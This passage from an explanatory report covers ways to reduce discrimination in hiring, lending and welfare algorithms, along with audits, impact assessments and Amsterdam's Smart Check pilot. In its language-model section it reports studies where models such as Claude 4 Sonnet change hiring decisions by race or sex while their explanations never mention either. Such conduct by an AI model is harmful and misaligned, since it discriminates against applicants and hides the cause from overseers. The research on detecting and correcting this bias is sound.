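The method's version of the four-fifths rule can miss a penalty applied equally to a whole group, because it ranks each altered version only against others of the same kind. Older women, for example, compete only with older women. If the system took the same number of points from all of them, their order and the shortlist would not change, but they would all lose places when ranked with younger men. Comparing scores would expose such a penalty, and in this demonstration the average scores rose very slightly in all nine altered versions. A vendor should still rank the groups together, as employers do.

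Each version also changed several characteristics at once, so the test cannot show whether age, sex or disability caused the results to change. The team used a fixed rule, rather than recruiters' judgments, to label applicants "suitable" or "unsuitable", and ran the experiment only once. It recommends running repeated trials before anyone relies on such results, and monitoring real applicants afterwards.

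Automated tests are most useful for catching changes between one release and the next. A vendor can run the same résumés through the old and new versions overnight and hold back an update that treats a group worse than the old version did.

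## Reducing disparities in the design of a system

When a developer finds a disparity in testing, it can change the training data, the training objective, or the threshold that turns the model's scores into decisions. It can also train many models and pick one with a smaller disparity. These corrections usually make the model somewhat less accurate or cost money. Most of them require data about people's race or sex, and lawyers worry that using such data is itself disparate treatment.

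### Data, objective and threshold

Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. In a version proposed by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the weights make the favourable outcome equally common in every group:

weight = (group's share of cases × outcome's share of cases) / share of cases with both.

In the earlier lending example, a bank's officers approved 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, although both groups were equally likely to repay. They approved 45% of all applicants, so they would have approved about 45 in each group if race had made no difference. Each approved white applicant therefore counts as 45/60 = 0.75 of a case, and each approved Black applicant as 45/30 = 1.5 cases. By the same reasoning, each white refusal counts as 1.375 cases and each Black refusal as about 0.79.

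Before reweighting, a model with district as its only input predicted a 54% chance of approval in North and 36% in South. With the weights, approvals come to 48 × 0.75 + 6 × 1.5 = 45 out of 100 in North and 12 × 0.75 + 24 × 1.5 = 45 out of 100 in South, so the model now predicts 45% for both. The bank can no longer use district to choose between applicants, but in this example district predicted approval only because of how the officers had treated race.

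The bank needs to know the race of past applicants to calculate the weights, but not the race of new ones. Reweighting makes sense when a developer distrusts the recorded outcomes. If the records are accurate and the groups repay at different rates, the model will learn a false pattern from the weighted data, and the bank will misjudge some risks.

Changing the training objective leaves the records alone. A model normally learns by minimising its errors. The developer can add a penalty for unequal selection rates, so that the model minimises

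error rate + λ × |selection rate of group A − selection rate of group B|.

The number λ sets how much a disparity counts when it is added to the error rate. Suppose one model misjudges 20% of applicants and has a 12-point gap between groups, while another misjudges 21% and has a 5-point gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.212 and 0.215, so the first model has the lower total. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.224 and 0.220, so the second does. Someone has to decide whether closing the gap by seven points is worth one more mistake per hundred applicants. A developer can instead set a limit, such as a gap of no more than five points, and find the most accurate model that meets it. Both methods use group data during training, but the finished model doesn't have to.

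Changing the threshold is the easiest correction because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. An employer that sets the pass mark at 70 for men and 66 for women can equalise their selection rates exactly. But a woman who scores 68 then passes and a man with the same score fails because of his sex. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

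Lowering the cut-off for everyone is legally safer. In the earlier bell-curve example, passing 84% of the higher-scoring group instead of half raises the selection-rate ratio from 76% to 90%. But the employer must then interview many more people, so this works best when the software only removes clearly unsuitable applicants.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

Sometimes a developer can reduce a disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, because models that make the same number of mistakes can make them about different people. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and 25 of each would do it well. One model wrongly rejects ten women and wrongly accepts ten men, so it selects 35 men and 15 women. A second model wrongly accepts five and wrongly rejects five people of each sex, so it selects 25 men and 25 women. Both models are 80% accurate, but the first model's selection rate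 is 40 percentage points higher for men than for women, while the second's is the same for both.

Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as which records to set aside for testing, the order in which the computer processes the rest, and the random numbers it starts from. Changing any of them can produce a different but similarly accurate model, which researchers call model multiplicity. For *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues retrained standard models thousands of times on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. They used samples of only 3,000 people and expect models trained on a large lender's data to vary less.

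Multiplicity, the existence of several similarly accurate models for the same task, matters legally because one of those models may be less discriminatory than the one a company uses. A rejected applicant needs such an alternative for a legal challenge but can rarely find it without the company's data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative to a model with a disparate impact nearly always exists, so companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

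### The search, step by step

A basic search works like this:

1. Choose a measure of disparity and decide how much accuracy the company will give up.
2. Train a baseline model and many alternatives, varying the random numbers, training sample, inputs or settings.
3. Measure every model on records that none of them learned from.
4. Discard those whose accuracy falls below the baseline by more than the tolerance.
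5. Choose the remaining model with the smallest disparity.
6. Test it once on a third set of records, which played no part in the choice.

Suppose a company screens 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and will accept a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. It has three candidates:

| Model | Accuracy | Selection rates | Ratio | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 82.0% | 40% and 28% | 70% | Yes |
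| B | 81.4% | 37% and 31% | 84% | Yes |
| C | 79.5% | 35% and 33% | 94% | No |

The company chooses B. Compared with A, B passes 150 more applicants from the second group and 150 fewer from the first, and it makes about 60 more errors among the 10,000 applicants. The company would have kept A and its 70% ratio if its tolerance had been zero, and it would have chosen C if its tolerance had been three points.

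So the result depends heavily on the tolerance, which the law doesn't clearly define. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", is "approximately equally effective", or serves the same purpose. Hays and colleagues note a similar uncertainty about cost. In 2020 the federal housing department stressed that companies need not accept materially greater costs, but in 2023 it said an alternative doesn't fail merely because it adds some cost.

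Companies searching for a less discriminatory algorithm also have to decide which types of model to consider. Most research compares versions of one type, but *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across types as well, with mortgage lending as its example.

### Knowing when to stop

Critics of a duty to search point out that the next model might always be better, so a company could never prove that it had done enough. Hays and colleagues offer a way to prove it. After a company has trained n models at random, it can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one having a smaller measured disparity is no more than

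1 − (20(n − 1) + 1)^(−1/(n − 1)).

After a company has trained 1,000 models, the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap between groups than the best so far is about 1%. If the best gap so far is six percentage points, the next model cannot reduce it by more than six, so the expected reduction is at most about 0.06 points. The company can stop when that reduction is worth less than the cost of training another model, and it can show a court the calculation.

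In the team's experiments, the actual gains shrank much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. The stopping rule generally led the team to train tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage data. Training some four million small models cost only about $165, but a large lender's models would cost far more to train.

A small measured disparity can also result from luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of ten points, and measurement error typically shifts each measurement by two points in either direction. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 measurements will be about five points. A company that picks this model will think it has halved the disparity, but the gap will return to ten points on new applicants.

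Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether choosing the model with the smallest disparity on one set of records also reduces disparity on new records. They repeatedly drew 100 models, made that choice and measured the result on a second set. With census data on income, the choice reduced the gap on new records by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by about one or two points for the others. Predictions became slightly more useful for some types of model and less useful for others. With a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial disparity was tiny, they found no reliable reduction. The search picked the model that was best on new records only about 1% of the time, the same rate as choosing at random.

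They conclude that courts should not punish a company merely for rejecting a model that later proved less discriminatory than the one it chose, because even a company that searches carefully will often reject such a model.

People who sue face the same problem. A rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old data has perfect accuracy there, and if it approves every applicant in the new data, it has no disparity there. It would pass a purely numerical test but be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore think a court should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on future applicants, and be wary of a complicated model fitted to data already in the case.

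Accuracy and equal selection rates can conflict, but in principle an employer can usually narrow the gap in selection rates without losing accuracy. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another would do a job well. A perfect screen would select the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. The employer could close that gap with the fewest errors by rejecting 200 good applicants from the first group, which would leave the screen 90% accurate. Any screen that is no more than 90% accurate therefore has an alternative that is at least as accurate and has no gap. Few hiring tools are more than 90% accurate.

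However, the calculation assumes the employer knows how every applicant would perform, so it shows that an alternative exists but not how to find it. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding an improvement of any size can take a computer impractically long in the worst case. But an employer with full information could quickly get very close to the best model, so a rule that required only substantial improvements would avoid most of this difficulty.

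### What American lenders do

Lenders have tried to reduce disparities in statistical models for decades, because federal law has banned discrimination in lending since the late 1960s and 1970s. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed account of this work, drawing on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a designated fair lending team.

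The team usually starts by sorting models by risk, giving more scrutiny to those more likely to affect customers and the most to those that decide who gets a loan or at what price. Staff then review the inputs for protected characteristics and their proxies. Some lenders keep a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need further analysis and a green list of inputs with a clear connection to credit.

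Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact, mostly by sex and estimated race. They compare groups' approval rates or average scores and check whether the differences are large and statistically significant. One lender instead compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rate. If the model didn't widen the existing gap between groups, the lender considered the model low risk. Such a test would accept most disparities that already exist.

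If a model fails, most lenders use a method called drop-one. They remove one input, retrain the model, check its accuracy and disparity, then put the input back and try the next. This can work for a simple model with a few dozen inputs, but in a complex one the remaining inputs can supply the same information as the missing one, as Prince and Schwarcz argued about proxies. Several of the people interviewed said the method no longer worked. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1 to 2% of the best.

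Because lenders worry about disparate treatment, many do not let the people who build a model see applicants' race or even the results of the disparity tests. One engineer explained that builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it. The builders and testers then passed versions back and forth. Another lender gave builders a tool that estimated bias, but limited how often they could use it to keep them from working out applicants' race from repeated results.

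Many lenders go further and avoid any method that uses group data during training, which rules out reweighting and penalties. Black and colleagues think this reading of the law is too strict. They follow the law professor Pauline Kim, who argues that considering race while building a model is not necessarily disparate treatment. Comparing finished models by their effects on each group is different from using a model that treats two applicants differently because of their race, and some lenders' lawyers had accepted such comparisons. Until courts settle the matter, a lender that wants to avoid legal risk has a reason to use a weaker correction.

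Even when the fair-lending team finds a fairer model, business executives can refuse it. They weigh the legal risk against the cost, and the team can only advise. Some lenders accepted no loss of performance, and one participant recalled modellers objecting to a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy. Another noted that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

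The participants said that routine examinations by regulators drove this work more than lawsuits did. Bank examiners can visit a lender and inspect its records without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said their institution worried more about regulators because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". Employment law has no equivalent examinations, because the federal agency that enforces it acts almost entirely on complaints. Some lenders, though, searched mainly to have something to show the examiner, and one often skipped statistical tests because it believed it could defend its models as standard practice.

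These interviews are good evidence of how lenders organise their work, but not of how much discrimination that work prevents. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and did not speak to smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may have made their employers look better than they are, or exaggerated their own struggles. Nobody compared approval rates between lenders that did thorough searches and those that didn't. Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, an essay by one of the researchers, acknowledges that we don't know what lending would have looked like without this supervision. The interviews took place before the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its main lending rule, so lenders may since have cut back on this work.

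### Repairing a language model

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model usually cannot retrain it thousands of times, so the obvious correction is to instruct it to ignore race and sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple test, where the model saw little more than a résumé, the instructions nearly eliminated differences between groups.

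The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The racial gap grew from 2 points to 11 with Mistral Small, an open model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these models for their reasons first removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers added the 10% limit.

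The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its explanations never mentioned either. The bias persisted after the researchers removed a possible cause, phrases about diversity in the company descriptions.

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to repair the models from inside. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers gave a model matched texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction along which the model appears to represent race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. When the model reads a new application, the repair moves its activations to the midpoint of each direction:

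v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the application's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If applications with white names average 8 on this scale and those with Black names average 4, the repair places every application at 6 and leaves the rest of its activations unchanged.

Across four open models, this repair usually reduced gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, instead of Georgetown or Emory. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and most of their scenarios had no detailed job description. The repair also requires access to the model's internals, which employers don't have when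 they use GPT-4o or Claude through their ordinary services.

### Later evidence on internal repairs

No later study has repeated this repair on the same task, but tests of related methods have given mixed results. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients and also to words such as "cocaine". When they asked one model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. In more realistic tasks based on patients' notes, switching off the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

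*DSO* (2025) used a hiring task to test models that read both images and text. In the smaller model, a measure of gender bias within occupations started at 35.2%. An instruction reduced it to 34.6%, and two older ways of editing activations reduced it to 33.9% and 30.0%. A new method, which optimises the edits to reduce bias, reduced it to 17.6%, while accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 94.8% to 91.8%.

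Reducing bias in a model can create other problems. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), techniques aimed at racial bias lowered models' scores on a combined measure of language quality and stereotyping, for both race and professions. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) warns that removing too much from a model can damage useful abilities, such as recognising minority names in a translation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out that removing too little can give false reassurance.

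A model may also encode information that doesn't appear to affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved both groups at the same rate, yet the difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified this difference and put it back into a middle layer, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in certain subsets. They could also make the model biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters. These deliberate interventions don't show that ordinary applicants face discrimination, but they give lenders a reason to retest a model after adapting it.

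Simpler changes to the system around the model may be enough for many employers. In the Japanese résumé study described earlier, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, an instruction to disregard gender failed in all five models, but deleting the applicant's name removed nearly all of the preference for women. Deleting names works less well when a college or club on the résumé also indicates gender.

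Another option is to take the final decision away from the model. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had models extract facts from each case and then applied a fixed scoring rule to those facts. Across nine models, this cut the share of decisions that changed with irrelevant details by a median of 49%. The employer can also read and defend the rule, which is harder to do with a model's unexplained judgement.

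The GPT-6 results of Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that newer models may need less correction for names. A correction designed for the 2025 models may not help in a later one, so an employer should measure a gap before paying to remove it.

### When the task is the problem

All these corrections take the system's purpose as given. Laufer and colleagues say they set aside the possibility that a company chose the wrong data or the wrong thing to predict. The clearest example of a wrong target is the hospital software, which predicted medical costs and which researchers improved by changing the target variable. Searching through thousands of models that all predicted costs would not have corrected the choice of target.

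A search can even reject the fairer model because its measured accuracy is lower. In the bank example, a model that approved everyone in North and nobody in South agreed with 59% of the loan officers' past decisions. No rule that treated the two districts alike could agree with more than 55%. A bank that tolerated a loss of only one or two points in accuracy would discard every such rule, although the discrimination came from the officers' decisions. Before setting a tolerance, a developer has to ask whether the model should match the recorded outcomes.

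Correcting a model's scores also does not fix what an organisation does with them. If the Dutch benefits office had adjusted its model to flag Dutch and foreign parents at equal rates, families would still have faced its all-or-nothing demands for repayment.

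## Impact assessments, pilots and audits as conditions of release

After a system has been tested and corrected, someone still has to look at the results and decide whether to use it. Governments have tried several procedures for this, including written impact assessments, trials on real cases, outside audits and human review of individual decisions. The evidence so far suggests that these procedures work best when a bad result obliges somebody to act.

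### Canada's questionnaire

Before a Canadian federal department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the procedure. Officials fill in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publish the final version. They answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, such as whether a decision is reversible and whether the software uses personal data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as data checks, audit trails and appeals. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, its risk score falls by 15%.

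The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table lists some of these duties as they stood before the government amended the directive in June 2025.

| Level | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
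|---|---|---|---|
| I (little impact) | None | Software may decide | None |
| II (moderate) | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III (high) | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Suppose a department's software for assessing disability claims scores 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, or level III, so a person must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for precautions, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%. That puts the project at level II, where the software may decide alone. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the discount applies whether or not they address the risk that produced the high score.

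Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a poorly understood system can look safer on the risk questions than a well understood one. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points for precautions, so a department can get the full discount without earning any points for consultation.

Expert reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they check the department's answers against its documents and confirm the level before going further. The department must publish the review, or a summary, before launch. It may reject the reviewers' recommendations if it gives reasons.

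### What completed assessments contain

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a completed assessment for software that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The immigration department's answers placed the software at level II. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, so the assessment contained little about which applicant details the model used or how it sorted people. The department described bias tests, audit trails and other checks, but many of the supporting documents were not public.

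The department judged that the system would have little or no effect on people's rights, partly because it never refuses anyone. But it could still disadvantage applicants from some countries by quickly approving fewer of them, leaving more to wait longer for an officer. The published answers don't let outsiders check whether this happens.

Das and colleagues compared the assessment with posts by visa applicants on Reddit. One poster asked why a friend with C$1,500 had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient money. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and was unsure whether to apply again after a refusal. The posts show that applicants had to guess at the criteria even though the department had published an assessment and an expert review. They can't show that the software caused any refusal or delay.

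An earlier critique, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), looked at the assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews. It found yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, but little about why the tool might cause harm. The Government of Canada reports in *Progress on AI in government* that it has since added more detailed questions.

### Europe's assessment and the role of affected people

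From December 2027, Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it will affect, the specific harms it could cause them, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority.

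Deployers have to describe particular harms to particular groups, which Canada's questionnaire largely lets departments avoid doing. But the assessment produces no score, and deployers don't need the authority's approval to go ahead. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI to screen job applicants are exempt.

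Neither system gives affected people a veto. The preamble to the European law suggests involving their representatives where appropriate, and Canada's guide recommends including them in expert reviews where possible. People who live with a benefits system may know about problems its designers missed, such as which documents a single parent can't easily get. But they may also object to the whole project, and a consultation about design doesn't let them stop it.

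Dutch public bodies have their own human rights assessment for algorithms, which researchers at Utrecht University developed in 2021. Utrecht University (2024) reported that government bodies tried it on 15 algorithms in 2023 and 2024. Amsterdam used it for a welfare project called Smart Check.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

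The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the reporters several versions of its welfare model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests and city staff ran them on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

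The city had taken many precautions. It chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain, limited it to 15 inputs such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. It also completed assessments of privacy, human rights and security. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the project in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check every flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the decision. Staff also received training on the danger of trusting the model too readily.

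City staff presented the plan in 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but they still opposed the project. In March 2022 they called on the city to abandon it, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

### The bias the city found and corrected

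The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
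|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigating, the difference was 70%. On the last measure, the model was less accurate about Dutch applicants.

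The figures imply that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in the data did not need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. Because of the city's choice, even if the second row had been exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about a third more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant who had also done nothing wrong.

Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged, so the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the opposite among those who had not needed it. This nearly closed the gap, but it widened the difference between full-time parents and other applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more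 likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What the live pilot showed

The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The reporters found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

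Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged so many people because its threshold was probably too low. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about another year to test and refine it.

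The pilot's design also limited what the city could learn. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' check entirely, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. The city could have run the model in the background while caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate. The city would still have needed to investigate some of the applicants flagged only by the model to find out whether those flags were right.

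In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards work?

On one reading they did, because the city looked for bias, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were poor. The national benefits office, by contrast, used its childcare model for years. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the city's project, pointed out that stopping the city's model meant returning to caseworkers who were also biased. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

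The Participation Council's members and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project should never have begun. De Zwart argued that a model balanced by nationality could still treat migrant women unfairly, and that correcting for them could leave a smaller group worse off. He also asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

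The pilot was a useful guardrail. The written assessments were less useful, because the system passed them and the consultants' review, then failed on real applications. The council's members had no statistical results in 2022, but they didn't need any to object that the system was disproportionate. If only 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city should have decided whether to predict suspicion at all before paying for a model.

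The city still has to deal with the caseworkers' bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes plans to check some people at random as well as those who arouse suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group makes errors, which the city cannot learn from records of suspicious cases.

### New York's audit law

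Amsterdam published details of its model voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires disclosure from employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with selection-rate ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and must tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

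*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) summarises early research on compliance. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 5% had posted an audit. Nearly all of those audits reported ratios above 80%. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 public audits in 2025 and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias."

An employer that publishes no audit has not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that sees a bad result can decide that a recruiter's opinion counts for more than the software, and publish nothing. The published audits therefore probably show better results than an audit of the average tool would.

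In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Unlike bank examiners, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. Complaints are likely to be rare because few applicants know that software screened them.

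Even full compliance might have achieved little. The law doesn't forbid employers from using a tool with a poor ratio, although an applicant could cite the figures in a discrimination lawsuit. Disclosure can change employers' behaviour if applicants, journalists or regulators read the results and respond. In New York, the audits were hard to find, and employers could reasonably expect that nobody would check.

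### Auditing a whole hiring process

New York's law concerns the tool, but applicants care about the whole process. Gemma Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, examined that process at Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa. When an employer submits a vacancy, an analyst there chooses keywords and filters, searches for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

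Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for particular types of job showed a different pattern.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 79% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 83% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 76% |
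| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 103% |

The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 a year lower, and a gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the records.

These figures cannot show who or what caused the disparities. The data did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of records lacked gender. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age but kept no record of whether they did. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to TalentClue's ranking method. The agency could have discovered these problems before adopting the platform by asking what the platform would log and what the vendor would disclose. Canada's directive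 similarly requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to test it.

### When a person makes the final decision

Companies and agencies often answer concerns about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators don't count merely approving the output as human involvement. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reported evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

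Even real human involvement in a decision may not prevent discrimination. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters deciding about real applicants, so the effect at an employer could be smaller.

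The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

A reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across hundreds, because each rejection may look reasonable by itself. Reviewers can also ignore good advice, as Kentucky's judges largely did with risk scores. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), concludes that how well human oversight works depends heavily on its design.

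One design hides the software's recommendation from the reviewer. Canadian visa officers do not learn the rules the software uses or what it concluded about an application, which should make them less likely to defer to it. But they also cannot spot mistakes in its reasoning, so someone else has to check its results as a whole. An employer could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they correct, as long as no real applicant's result depends on the test.

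### Monitoring after release

Disparities also change after launch, so an audit from one year can be a poor guide to another. At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded attempt to reduce it.

Galdón-Clavell cautions that shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which could explain some of the narrowing. But if there were about as many men as women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 69% to 87%. Halving both rates would have left that ratio unchanged, so something else must have changed, perhaps the vacancies, the candidates or the analysts' habits.

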